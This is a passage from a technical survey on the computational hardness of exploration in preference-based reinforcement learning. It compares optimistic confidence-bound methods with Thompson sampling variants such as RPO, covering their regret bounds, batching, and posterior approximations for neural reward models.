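Suppose four steps are joined in a ring by edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. The pattern (+, −, +, −) cuts all four edges and has length √16 = 4. The pattern (+, +, −, −) cuts two edges and has length √8 ≈ 2.83. Flipping any single choice in the second pattern still leaves two cut edges, so a learner that looks for improvements one choice at a time finds none. The learner can check all 16 patterns for four steps, but it cannot check all 2^50 patterns for 50 steps.

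### What the hardness proofs cover

The maximum-cut argument assumes an arbitrary weight matrix, but in learning the matrix comes from past comparisons. For NP-hardness, both Efroni and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite an operations research theorem by Atamtürk and Gómez (2017) about choosing the best corner of a polytope when the objective's coefficients are part of the input. The theorem implies that no polynomial-time method works for every such objective unless P = NP, but it does not show that a learner's own comparisons ever produce a hard objective.

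In the chain, some sets of comparisons make maximising the bonus equivalent to finding a maximum cut. Suppose each step is a vertex of a graph with exactly three edges at each vertex, for which maximum cut is still NP-hard. Some comparisons are between trajectories that differ at only one step, with equally many for each step. There is also one comparison for each edge, between a trajectory that has +1 at both of the edge's steps and one that has −1 at both and agrees everywhere else. The edge comparisons reduce uncertainty more for matching signs than for opposite signs, so the bonus favours opposite signs. If the number of single-step comparisons per step is a large enough multiple of H, the entries of V_t⁻¹ for pairs of steps not joined by an edge are too small to affect the ranking of cuts of different sizes. The pattern of signs with the largest bonus then gives a maximum cut. If people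 also split evenly on every pair, the estimated reward is zero and only the bonus matters.

So the upper-confidence-bound step is NP-hard for some datasets a learner could have. However, an optimistic learner chooses its own comparisons, and the theorem these papers cite does not establish whether the learner would ever choose comparisons that produce such a dataset.

The shape of the action set also matters. In *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025) study a learner that picks a point from an ellipsoid and observes a noisy linear reward. They write that they know of no polynomial-time implementation of the optimistic rule, even for a ball. That seems too pessimistic for the ball, where the step is to find the longest vector in the confidence ellipsoid. A ball has no corners to search, and standard methods solve this trust-region problem efficiently even though it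 also maximises a convex function.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a learner does not need the optimistic rule in their setting. Their algorithm estimates the length of θ, explores according to a fixed plan and then commits to one action. It reaches the optimal regret of order d√T with about dT + d² log(T/d) + d³ operations in total. However, the proof relies on the ellipsoid, so it does not cover MDPs, whose occupancy measures form a polytope.

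### Problems that are hard for every algorithm

A problem can be tractable even when one algorithm for it has a hard step, because another algorithm may avoid that step. *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm OLIVE keeps every value function consistent with its data and follows the most optimistic one. The paper proves that OLIVE's optimisation step is NP-hard even in MDPs with small tables of states and actions, although other algorithms solve these MDPs efficiently. The hard instances come from running OLIVE, and this kind of evidence is missing for the preference bonus.

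Some problems have no known efficient workaround, even when they require little data. In one example, a player faces a row of buttons. Pressing one of them displays a logic puzzle, and only the button labelled with the solution gives a reward. Two presses are enough to win, but the player must solve the puzzle before the second. If the puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, no polynomial-time player can always win unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. Collecting more data does not help, because the first press already gives the player all the information needed.

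*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves such a result for MDPs with deterministic transitions, a constant number of actions and optimal values that are linear in d known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy, but no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless RP = NP. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies block MDPs, where each observation, such as a camera image, comes from one of a few hidden states. It shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, exploring some block MDPs is computationally harder than solving the matching regression problem. Even an excellent method for fitting networks to data might therefore not make efficient exploration possible.

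These theorems concern learners that observe rewards, but they also apply to learning from preferences. As Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) note in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, anyone who has rewards can generate preferences from them. A fast preference algorithm would therefore give a fast reward algorithm for the same environments. The theorems also imply that the oracle Schlaginhaufen and colleagues assume cannot run in polynomial time in the environments of Kane and colleagues unless RP = NP. Polynomial-time oracles do exist for small tabular MDPs, where the difficulty comes from the optimistic bonus.

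### Costs that do not come from the norm

The bonus is one of several expensive parts of an optimistic algorithm, and removing it leaves the others in place.

With general reward functions, the learner has to search the confidence set itself. In each round, Wang and colleagues' P-OMLE algorithm searches all reward functions and transition models whose likelihood is close to the best, and finds the policy, reward and model that together give the highest value. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, so a class of 2^100 functions contributes a factor of only about 69, but checking those functions one at a time would take about 10^30 evaluations. For neural networks, the candidates form a continuum, and no known method reliably finds the most optimistic one.

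Language models have too many possible responses to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 responses of 100 tokens, and a computer that scored a billion per second would need 10^491 seconds to score them all. Enumeration would take this long even if the reward were known and the bonus were zero. The best token can't be chosen separately at each position, because a reward model scores the text as a whole and a word that improves one response may spoil another. If the reward were a sum of separate scores for the token at each position, 10 million evaluations (100,000 tokens at each of 100 positions) would be enough to find the best response. Foster and colleagues prove lower bounds on the computation that exploration needs in this setting.

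Refitting the reward is a milder problem. A learner that refits in every round has to reread all its earlier comparisons. Even if each refit reads each comparison only once, that adds up to about five billion readings over 100,000 rounds. Efroni and colleagues can avoid this because they fit numerical scores by least squares, so they can compute the estimate from a d × d matrix and a vector of running sums. The logistic loss has no such summary, because the curvature each answer contributes changes with θ.

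One remedy is to refit less often. Efroni and colleagues refit only when the determinant of the design matrix has grown by a factor of 1 + C since the last refit, and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use a similar rule. With C = 1 and the example from the previous section (10 features, 10,000 rounds, λ = 1), this means at most 99 refits. The part of the regret bound that comes from learning the reward grows by a factor of √(1 + C) ≈ 1.4.

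*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) avoids rereading past comparisons by storing only the current estimate θ_t and a matrix that accumulates the curvature of the loss from past answers. When a new answer y_t arrives for feature difference x_t, the learner computes the gradient of that answer's loss, (σ(⟨θ_t, x_t⟩) − y_t) x_t, and moves the estimate against it. The matrix makes the step small in directions that past comparisons have tested well and larger elsewhere. The learner can then discard the comparison, so an update takes as much computation in round 100,000 as in round 1. Li and colleagues prove that a confidence set can still be built around the estimate, which lets an optimistic algorithm use it, but the algorithm must still search for a good pair to compare.

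### Choosing from a finite list

If the learner has a short list of candidates, it can compute every bonus and take the largest. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, where each prompt has a finite list of responses. Their method, APO, finds the most uncertain pair of responses for each prompt, then asks people about the most uncertain of these pairs. With 5,000 prompts and 8 responses each, there are 140,000 pairs to check, which takes a computer little time.

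After T comparisons, the shortfall on every prompt is at most of order d√(κ/T), up to logarithmic factors, which matches the rate for optimistic policies. But Das and colleagues measure the shortfall against the best response on the list, so the bound can hold even when every response on the list is poor. If the list is 8 draws from the reference policy, a response with probability 1% appears on it 8% of the time. With 100 draws it appears 63% of the time, but a response with probability one in a million appears in only about one in 10,000 lists.

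Das and colleagues also prove that a learner who picks prompts uniformly at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two responses each. The responses differ in the same direction for every prompt except one, where they differ in another direction. With 10,000 prompts and 100 comparisons, the learner has at least a 98% chance of never seeing the exceptional prompt and getting the expected answer on all the others. It then picks the wrong response for the exceptional prompt and loses about 9 units of reward. Das and colleagues measure the loss on the worst prompt, but the average loss over all 10,000 prompts is less than 0.001.

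Das and colleagues tested a simpler version of APO that selects batches from a fixed pool of prompts and response pairs. They first trained a reward model based on GPT-2 to prefer positive film reviews. The model was more accurate when trained on 5% of the 5,000 comparisons, chosen by APO, than on 40% chosen at random. A policy trained using the reward model from APO's 10% of the data beat one trained using the reward model from the random 40% in 60% of cases. In a second experiment, with Google's small language model Gemma-2b and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the win rate over random selection was again 60%. In both experiments another model supplied the "true" rewards, and in the second, more than half of the training pairs were deliberately close calls. The results support choosing carefully from an existing pool, but the experiments did not test how to find responses outside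 it.

Choosing a batch all at once brings back a combinatorial problem, because two informative pairs may provide overlapping information. The simplified APO ranks all pairs before the batch starts and does not correct for this overlap. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead add one pair at a time and update the design matrix after each. They measure information by the logarithm of the determinant of this matrix. Under this measure, a given pair adds less information the more pairs the batch already contains. For λ ≥ 1, a standard theorem then guarantees that this greedy method gains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum information possible for a batch of that size.

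### A confidence set with fewer corners

Dani, Hayes and Kakade (2008), in *Stochastic Linear Optimization Under Bandit Feedback*, keep optimism but avoid the convex maximisation by replacing the confidence ellipsoid with a larger set that has only 2d corners. In the notation used here, this set contains every θ for which the absolute values of the coordinates of V_t^(1/2)(θ − θ̂_t) add up to at most √d · b_t. The ellipsoid fits inside because the absolute values of the coordinates of a vector of length at most b_t never add up to more than √d · b_t.

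For any fixed policy, the most favourable reward in the new set lies at one of its corners. The learner can therefore treat each corner in turn as the true reward and solve an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. It then keeps the policy with the largest optimistic advantage among the 2d solutions. In the chain of 50 choices, the learner solves 100 problems of about 100 operations each instead of searching through 10^15 patterns.

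Dani and colleagues studied numerical rewards, but the regret proof from the previous section still works when b_t is replaced by √d · b_t. The regret rises from order d√(κT) to order d^(3/2)√(κT), which multiplies the bound on the number of comparisons needed for a given average shortfall by d. The bound is ten times larger for 10 features and about 4,000 times larger for 4,096 features, a common width for the last layer of a language model. With 4,096 features, each round also requires 8,192 calls to the reinforcement-learning oracle. The looser set does not help if there is no efficient oracle.

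### Turning preferences back into rewards

Wang and colleagues instead leave exploration to an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their interface, P2R, supplies that algorithm with rewards inferred from comparisons. It first runs a random policy once to obtain a fixed reference trajectory τ_0. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R checks whether all the reward functions in its confidence set give nearly the same value for r(τ) − r(τ_0). If they do, P2R returns that value without human comparisons. If not, people compare τ with τ_0 many times, and P2R converts the share of comparisons that τ wins into a reward difference, which it uses to shrink the confidence set.

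For this to work, the true reward must belong to the class under consideration, and the curve that links rewards to preferences must be known and never too flat. The reinforcement-learning algorithm must also tolerate small errors. If it still finds a policy within ε of the best when every reward is off by up to g(ε), then P2R needs on the order of

κ² d_E² / g(ε)²

comparisons, up to logarithms, where d_E is the eluder dimension of the reward class. The algorithm needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards.

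In small tabular MDPs, the whole procedure runs in polynomial time if people compare single steps (one state and action against another), because the algorithm can then use ordinary bonuses for each state and action. Wang and colleagues bound the number of comparisons by order κ²H²S²A²/ε². With S = 100, A = 4, H = 20 and ε = 1, and with κ ≈ 5 because single-step rewards differ by at most 1, this is about 1.7 billion comparisons. The bound is loose largely because the proof is designed for general reward classes. Estimating each of the 400 rewards separately to within ε/H = 0.05 would take roughly 10,000 comparisons each, or 4 million in total. Both figures assume that repeated answers to the same comparison are independent, but a person asked twice will probably give the same answer.

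Single steps are also hard for people to judge. Someone can tell which of two CartPole runs went better, but whether one push to the left was better than another may depend on what happened later. If people compare whole trajectories instead, P2R can return only one reward per trajectory, so it needs an algorithm that can learn from such rewards. Wang and colleagues use an optimistic algorithm here, which again has to search a confidence set. Efroni and colleagues encountered convex maximisation in the same trajectory-feedback problem and avoided it with Thompson sampling.

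## What does Thompson sampling gain in computation, and what does it lose in regret?

In each round, Thompson sampling randomly draws one set of values that is plausible given the data and makes the choice that would be best if those values were true. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for comparing medical treatments. The newspaper with three headlines would draw a plausible click rate for each and show the headline with the highest draw. With the views and clicks given earlier, headline B's draw is higher than headline A's for about 6 visitors in 1,000, so the newspaper keeps testing B occasionally without computing a bonus.

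Schlaginhaufen and colleagues apply this idea to comparisons between policies. Each round of their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization (RPO), has four steps:

1. Fit θ̂_t to all the comparisons so far by logistic regression.
2. Draw a reward parameter θ̃_t from a Gaussian distribution with mean θ̂_t and covariance b_t² V_t⁻¹.
3. Use the reinforcement-learning oracle to find a policy π_t that is nearly optimal for θ̃_t.
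4. Run π_t and the previous policy π_{t−1} once each, and ask a person which trajectory is better.

For two policies with feature difference x, the draw shifts the estimated advantage by a random amount whose standard deviation, b_t ‖x‖_{V_t⁻¹}, equals the UCB bonus. In the earlier example with two features, the optimistic rule at first always chose B, the more uncertain policy. RPO chooses B when the drawn weight of the untested feature exceeds 1, which happens in 31% of draws. After 31 comparisons with B's feature difference, the optimistic rule switched to A, but RPO would still choose B about one time in six.

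### One linear objective

Once the algorithm has drawn θ̃_t, the value of a policy π is ⟨θ̃_t, φ(π)⟩. This value is linear in the occupancy measure, so dynamic programming can maximise it step by step. The uncertainty now enters through the sampled reward, so the objective does not contain the norm that made the UCB step a convex maximisation.

In the chain of binary choices, suppose the estimated reward is zero, b_t = 1, and the uncertainty matrix V_t⁻¹ is almost exactly the Laplacian of the four-step ring. The optimistic rule has to find the maximum cut, which is the alternating pattern with weighted length 4. RPO draws four weights and gives each step the sign of its weight. The weights of neighbouring steps have correlation −½, so neighbours get opposite signs in two-thirds of draws. The whole pattern is the maximum cut in one-third of draws, compared with one-eighth if the signs were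 chosen by coin toss.

On a chain of 50 steps, a draw will rarely produce the maximum cut, but the regret proof requires only that the best policy for the drawn reward have a large enough advantage under that reward. In the ring, this advantage is the sum of the absolute values of the four weights, which averages about 4.5, more than the 4 that the optimistic rule would find. RPO reaches this higher figure without solving an NP-hard problem, because the Gaussian often produces rewards outside the confidence set.

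### Why occasional optimism is enough

Write Δ_t(θ) for the largest advantage over π′_t that any policy has under reward θ, where π′_t = π_{t−1}. If the oracle is exact, the shortfall of π_t is

V* − V(π_t) = [Δ_t(θ*) − Δ_t(θ̃_t)] + ⟨θ̃_t − θ*, φ(π_t) − φ(π′_t)⟩.

The last term is an estimation error, much as in the UCB proof. The new difficulty is the bracketed expression, which an optimistic algorithm keeps at or below zero in every round but which can be positive here, because a random draw can underestimate the best policy's value.

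Schlaginhaufen and colleagues show that a draw is optimistic, meaning that Δ_t(θ̃_t) ≥ Δ_t(θ*), with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)) ≈ 0.086 whenever θ* is in the confidence set. Rescaling the confidence ellipsoid to a ball of radius 1 around the estimate turns the draw into a standard Gaussian vector. Δ_t is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, so its maximum over the ball is at some point u on the surface. Convexity also means that Δ_t is at least this high everywhere beyond the plane that touches the ball at u. A draw is therefore optimistic if its component along u is at least 1, which has probability 0.159 for a Gaussian, whatever the number of features. The 0.086 comes from a looser standard inequality. The proof doesn't require finding u, which would be the hard maximisation.

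Let p be the probability of an optimistic draw. The true advantage Δ_t(θ*) is at most the average advantage under optimistic draws. With high probability, every draw lies within c·b_t of the estimate, where c is of order √d up to logarithms. The bracket is therefore at most 2c·b_t times the average weighted length ‖φ(π_t) − φ(π′_t)‖_{V_t⁻¹} over the optimistic draws. Since optimistic draws make up at least a fraction p of all draws, that average is at most 1/p times the average over all draws. The elliptical potential argument then bounds the sum of the lengths as before.

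Abeille and Lazaric (2016) introduced this proof approach for linear bandits in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*. They point out that an optimistic draw also leads to an action that explores the directions where better estimates reduce regret in later, non-optimistic rounds.

The previous policy is a convenient comparator because it doesn't depend on the current draw, so Δ_t is a fixed function when the algorithm draws θ̃_t. *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) also describes a practical advantage over early RLHF work, which often compared two trajectories from the same policy. As that policy becomes more predictable, the two trajectories become more alike and comparing them becomes less informative.

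### The price of a wider draw

A Gaussian vector in d dimensions has a length of about √d, so with many features most draws fall outside the confidence ellipsoid. The draws are deliberately spread this widely. A Bayesian posterior would be narrower by a factor of about √d, and the Gaussian vector would then need a component of √d along u, rather than 1, for the argument above to hold. With 10 features, the guaranteed probability of optimism would drop from 16% to 0.08%. With 100 features, it would be less than one in 10²².

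With the wider draw, the regret bound is of order √(κd³T) instead of d√(κT), up to logarithms, so it grows by a factor of √d. The sampling proof also multiplies b_T and the summed weighted lengths by 3c/p, which is about 640 for d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, while the optimistic proof multiplies them by 2. Both factors come from upper bounds, so they don't show that sampling has 300 times as much regret.

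Efroni and colleagues compared the two methods in their trajectory-feedback setting, where the learner sees total scores instead of comparisons. With S states and A actions there are SA unknown rewards, so d = SA. Leaving out logarithms and assuming SA ≥ H, their results are:

| Exploration of rewards | Transitions | Regret | Operations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Known | SAH√T | Computationally hard |
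| Sampling | Known | (SA)^(3/2) H√T | (SA)³ + S²A(H + A) |
| Sampling | Learned | S²A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √T | (SA)³ + S²A(H + A) |

With 25 states and 4 actions, SA = 100, and the regret bound for Thompson sampling is ten times the bound for optimism when the transitions are known. Average regret per episode shrinks like 1/√T, so Thompson sampling needs 100 times as many episodes for its bound to guarantee the same average. Each episode of Thompson sampling takes about 1.06 million operations when H = 20, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second.

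Most of that work is computing the square root of a matrix to draw correlated noise. Efroni and colleagues therefore recompute the root only at their occasional refits. Refitting each time the determinant doubles lowers the average over a million episodes to about 62,000 operations per episode, most of them for planning and updating the matrix's inverse.

When the transitions are unknown, Efroni and colleagues combine sampling with optimism. They draw the reward at random and add the visit-count bonus of ordinary reinforcement learning, which still works because the learner observes every transition separately. Learning the transitions adds a factor of √(SH), about 22 in the example. Efroni and colleagues expect the √S part to appear under optimism too, so it isn't due to sampling.

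### Is the extra √d necessary?

Optimistic algorithms achieve regret of order d√T, the limit set by the information in comparisons, so that limit doesn't explain Thompson sampling's extra regret. The question is whether a tractable algorithm, or Thompson sampling in particular, can also reach that rate.

For Thompson sampling in linear bandits, the widening is necessary in the worst case. In *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) constructed problems in which the unwidened version has regret proportional to T for a number of rounds exponential in d. In *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, however, Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) removed the extra factor for action sets that are smooth and curved everywhere, such as a ball. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that these assumptions don't carry over directly to their setting.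 For example, the occupancy measures of a small MDP form a polytope, which has flat faces and corners. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether the polytope's special structure allows a better bound.

Using the confidence set with 2d corners also increases regret by a factor of √d, and it takes 2d oracle calls per round, compared with one for Thompson sampling. Both methods have this extra factor, but that doesn't prove that every tractable method must have it.

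### Regret against the number of questions

Wu and Sun avoid needing the reinforcement-learning oracle by assuming a linear MDP, in which both the reward and the probability of each next state are linear in d known features. Every small tabular MDP is linear in this sense, with one feature for each state-action pair.

Their algorithm draws a reward as RPO does and then works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates future value by least squares and adds Gaussian noise to that estimate too. For actions whose features are poorly tested, it replaces the noisy estimate with the largest value still possible, because noise there could make the estimate far too high or too low. With the Bradley–Terry model and finitely many actions, every step runs in polynomial time. Wu and Sun describe the algorithm as the first, even for tabular MDPs, to combine polynomial running time with regret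 that grows more slowly than T when the only feedback is preferences.

The algorithm also chooses when to request a comparison. After generating two trajectories, it draws many pairs of plausible reward functions and computes the difference in reward between the trajectories under each function. It requests a person's comparison only if, on average, the two functions in a pair give differences that are more than a threshold ε apart. Skipping the other comparisons adds regret of order ε√d per round. For a fixed problem, the number of requests is at most of order 1/ε², because each answer to an uncertain comparison reduces the remaining uncertainty.

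Setting ε = T^(−a), with a between 0 and ½, gives regret of order T^(1−a) with about T^(2a) questions. Ignoring constants, a = ½ gives regret of order 1,000 over a million rounds, but requires a question in every round. Lowering a to ¼ reduces the number of questions to about 1,000 and raises regret to order 32,000. Sekhari and colleagues proved in 2023 that no algorithm can improve these exponents in general, because on some problems any algorithm with regret of order T^(1−a) needs on the order of T^(2a) questions.

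The regret bound's large constants make the theorem less informative about real problems. One term in the bound is d^(17/2) H^(11/2), which is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for 10 features and 20 steps. Wu and Sun define regret as the sum of both policies' shortfalls, so it can never exceed 2HT. The bound is therefore uninformative until T reaches about 10¹⁴, even if every hidden constant is 1. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

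RPO improves the main dependence on the number of features from d³ to d^(3/2). With 10 features, that factor falls from 1,000 to about 32. RPO also applies to any MDP for which the oracle exists. But its regret includes only the T pairs of policies in the comparison rounds. If the oracle has to explore the environment to find a good policy for θ̃_t, the bound leaves out those trajectories. Wu and Sun count all the trajectories their algorithm generates.

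### Finding a good final policy

A company that releases only its final model can use a second version of RPO. This version draws θ̃_t from a Gaussian centred on zero instead of on the estimate, so the draw doesn't use what the data show about which policies are good. In the example with two features, the drawn weight is typically around 0.02 in size for the well-tested feature and around 2 for the untested one. The oracle therefore returns a policy with as much or as little of the untested feature as possible. Such policies may be terrible, and the regret can grow in proportion to T.

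At the end, the algorithm averages its estimates of θ and calls the oracle to get a policy for that average. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that this policy is within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. They report that the interface Wang and colleagues built needs κ²d³/ε², which is 150 times as many when κ = 150.

### Fewer questions through experimental design

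Both versions of RPO query an annotator in every round, so the annotator would have to wait while the computer trains each new policy. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that works in batches. It holds the estimate fixed, draws many rewards around it and finds a policy for each. It runs each new policy alongside the best policy for the current estimate and stores the pairs of trajectories without labels. The batch ends when the stored pairs, if labelled, would increase the determinant enough to trigger a refit. In the earlier example with at most 99 refits in 10,000 rounds, a batch contains at least 100 pairs on average, and different people can label them at the same time.

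The algorithm then chooses which pairs to label using the greedy experimental-design method from the previous section. It may select a pair more than once, and it stops when the determinant is at least as large as it would be if every pair were labelled once. Suppose there is one feature, λ = 1, and the batch contains nine pairs that differ by 0.1 and one pair that differs by 1. Labelling all ten once would raise V from 1 to 2.09. Labelling the last pair twice raises it to 3, so two answers are enough. This assumes that the two answers are independent, as they might be if they come from different annotators.

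The number of labels saved depends on the batch. When no pair is much more informative than the others, the algorithm may have to label as many pairs as it collected. No saving is guaranteed, because by the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, achieving regret of order √T requires a number of questions proportional to T in the worst case.

### The cart-pole experiment

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their algorithms on the CartPole task in Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator from Nvidia. They did 10 runs of 30 rounds, using a different random seed for each run. In each round, PPO trained a policy for the drawn reward in 30 steps, and the simulated annotator made five comparisons. A run therefore used at most 150 comparisons and took just under three minutes on one desktop computer with a high-end graphics card.

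RPO and its batch versions all performed about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The version with experimental design performed best in the regret experiment and needed the fewest comparisons. In the pure-exploration experiment, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues report that the PPO baseline queried the true reward 4,915,200 times (24 × 4,096 × 50), while RPO and its batch versions used at most 150 comparisons.

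This greatly reduces the number of labels needed, but not the computation. Within each round, PPO trained on the learned reward, which required no new labels. If each PPO step used the same 24 × 4,096 simulated steps as the baseline, the 900 PPO steps in a run needed about 88 million simulated steps, 18 times as many as the baseline. The task also suits the method, because the reward is a weighted sum of known features and only a few weights have to be learned.

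The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of random draws, because it didn't include a version that acted on the current estimate without them. It also doesn't test the radius in the theorem, because Schlaginhaufen and colleagues set b_t to 0.01 + max(1, log t), which contains neither κ nor d and is only about 3.4 in the last round.

### What must be sampled from a general class

The draw is easy when the reward is linear, because the algorithm only samples from a Gaussian in d dimensions. For general classes of functions, the usual proposal is to draw from the Bayesian posterior, which weights each function by its prior probability multiplied by the probabilities it gives to all the answers so far.

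Wu and Sun analyse an algorithm that draws a reward function and a transition model from their posteriors. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, instead draw a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward after taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. Their regret bound is of order

κH √(D · log N · T),

where D is a version of the eluder dimension and N measures the size of the class.

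Both results concern Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over problems drawn from the prior. The widening is unnecessary for this average because, given the data, the drawn function and the true one have the same distribution, so the amount by which the draw undervalues the best policy averages to zero. The guarantee holds only on average and only if the prior is correct, so it is weaker than the bounds for RPO, which cover every problem that satisfies their assumptions.

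Feng and Fu call Thompson sampling "often more tractable" than methods based on confidence sets, but they give no procedure for drawing from the posterior. Their algorithm draws a function in one line and calls a planning oracle in another to turn it into a policy. Like Wu and Sun, they identify the posterior as the computational bottleneck. For a large class with no helpful structure, calculating every posterior weight requires evaluating every function, and an optimistic search through the class has the same problem.

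Exact sampling is no easier than fitting, which can be NP-hard for a general class of functions. If a dataset repeats the same comparisons often enough, almost all of the posterior weight falls on the functions that fit it best, so a draw will almost certainly be one of them. In the linear case, where the logistic loss is convex and the posterior has a single peak, standard random-walk methods can sample from the posterior approximately in polynomial time.

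Feng and Fu's statistical guarantee also has a gap. Their proof enlarges the class to include every posterior average that could arise. Even a finite class can then have log N proportional to T, because there are 2^T possible sequences of answers. In that case the bound grows in proportion to T, and Feng and Fu concede that regret may do so in general. They suggest treating nearly identical functions as one, but leave open which enlarged classes remain manageable.

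In practice, engineers approximate the posterior. Wu and Sun point to bootstrapping, which trains several models on resampled data and acts on one chosen at random. Feng and Fu observe that approximate sampling can perform about as well as exact sampling, but without a theoretical guarantee.

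## Does the Thompson sampling guarantee survive in a large neural network?

For a linear reward, a Thompson draw is one sample from a Gaussian in d dimensions. But reward models for language models are neural networks with billions of weights, and no known method samples from the exact posterior of such a network in a reasonable time. Algorithms for language models therefore sample from an approximation. The regret bounds for exact sampling do not automatically apply to these approximations, and some that look accurate make regret grow in proportion to T.

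A computer can evaluate the posterior density of any setting of the weights, up to a constant factor, by running the network on every past comparison. To sample from the posterior, it must also find the settings that hold most of the probability, and a network's loss can have a huge number of separate low-loss regions. For a model with nine billion weights, describing one of these regions by a Gaussian would take a covariance matrix with about 8 × 10^19 entries. Storing that matrix would take roughly 300 million terabytes.

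*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out two further obstacles. Even after drawing a reward from the posterior, the algorithm would have to find the response with the highest reward among all possible texts. It would also have to produce a language model that generates good text, since a reward model only scores existing text.

### Ensembles, epistemic networks and Langevin sampling

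In *Ensemble Sampling*, Lu and Van Roy (2017) proposed keeping m models, each trained on a slightly different version of the data. In each round the learner picks one at random and acts as if it were correct.

The linear case with numerical rewards shows why this resembles Thompson sampling. Each model j starts from its own random vector ζ_j and adds its own Gaussian noise ξ_{s,j} to the reward observed in round s. Its estimate is

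θ̂_t + V_t⁻¹ s_j, where s_j = √λ ζ_j + Σ_s ξ_{s,j} x_s.

If the x_s were fixed in advance, s_j would have covariance λI + Σ_s x_s x_sᵀ = V_t, and the estimate would have covariance V_t⁻¹, making it exactly a Thompson draw before any widening. But the learner uses the models to choose the x_s, and each model keeps its old noise from round to round. If every model underestimates the value of some action, the learner may never try it and so never correct the mistake.

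An epistemic neural network is a more general form of the same idea, with an extra input Z called the epistemic index. Each value of Z gives one reward function, so drawing Z at random draws a random reward function. In an ensemble, Z identifies the model. To save computation, the models usually share a backbone, which is a language model that turns each response into a list of features. They differ only in a small network on top, called a head. Some designs also give each head a random component that training never changes. The trainable part learns to correct this component for responses like those people have compared. The random components still make the heads disagree on other responses.

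Langevin sampling turns gradient descent into a random walk. Each step moves the weights φ down the gradient and adds noise:

φ ← φ − h∇L(φ) + √(2h) ξ,

where L is the negative logarithm of the posterior density, h is the step size and ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. After enough small steps, the walk visits each region about as often as the posterior requires. With several valleys this can take very long. If the density on the ridge between two valleys is e^20 times lower than on the valley floor, crossing takes on the order of 500 million times as long as moving around within one valley.

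*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) describes earlier work that reached the optimal regret rate in multi-armed bandits by combining Langevin sampling with Thompson sampling. A similar approach works for linear rewards. Both results rely on the sampling error vanishing as data accumulate.

### Small errors, linear regret

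*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) proves that regret can grow in proportion to T, even with two arms, when the approximation error stays small but does not vanish. The error is measured by the α-divergence between the exact posterior Π and the approximation Q. This family of divergences includes the KL divergence in both directions.

Suppose Q follows Π in 99% of draws and favours the worse arm in the other 1%. Then KL(Π ‖ Q) never exceeds about 0.01, because Q gives every outcome at least 99% of the probability that Π gives it. But the learner still chooses the worse arm at least 1% of the time, however much data it has. If that arm yields 0.1 less reward per round, the regret after a million rounds is at least 1,000.

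An approximation can also explore too little. Suppose arm 1 is better, the prior gives this only a 10% chance, and results from arm 2 carry no information about which arm is better. If the approximation Q gives it zero probability instead, the learner always chooses arm 2. It therefore never gets evidence that would change the exact posterior Π, and KL(Q ‖ Π) stays at −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. With the same gap of 0.1 between the arms, the regret after a million rounds is 100,000.

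Phan and colleagues show that a little forced exploration fixes the second problem. The learner picks an arm uniformly at random with a probability that shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the total number of random picks keeps growing. If the probability is 1/t in round t, the learner makes about 14 random picks in a million rounds, and the regret grows more slowly than T. Forced exploration doesn't help in the first example, where the learner already explores too much.

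Bounding the error in both directions rules out both examples. In the first, KL(Q ‖ Π) grows without limit as Π becomes certain, and in the second, KL(Π ‖ Q) is infinite. For linear bandits, Huang and colleagues prove that a bound of this kind, on two suitable α-divergences, is enough for Thompson sampling to keep its regret of order d^(3/2)√T, with larger constants. They also show that bounding only one of the divergences is not enough. But for a neural network, checking either bound would require the exact posterior.

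### How large must an ensemble be?

Lu and Van Roy argued that the number of models only needs to grow like log T over T rounds, but later researchers found their proof incorrect. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (Qin, Wen and colleagues, 2022) bounds the Bayesian regret, but the bound needs about KT/d models to match the rate of exact Thompson sampling, where K is the number of arms and d the number of features. With 100 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds, that is about 100,000 models, or ten per round.

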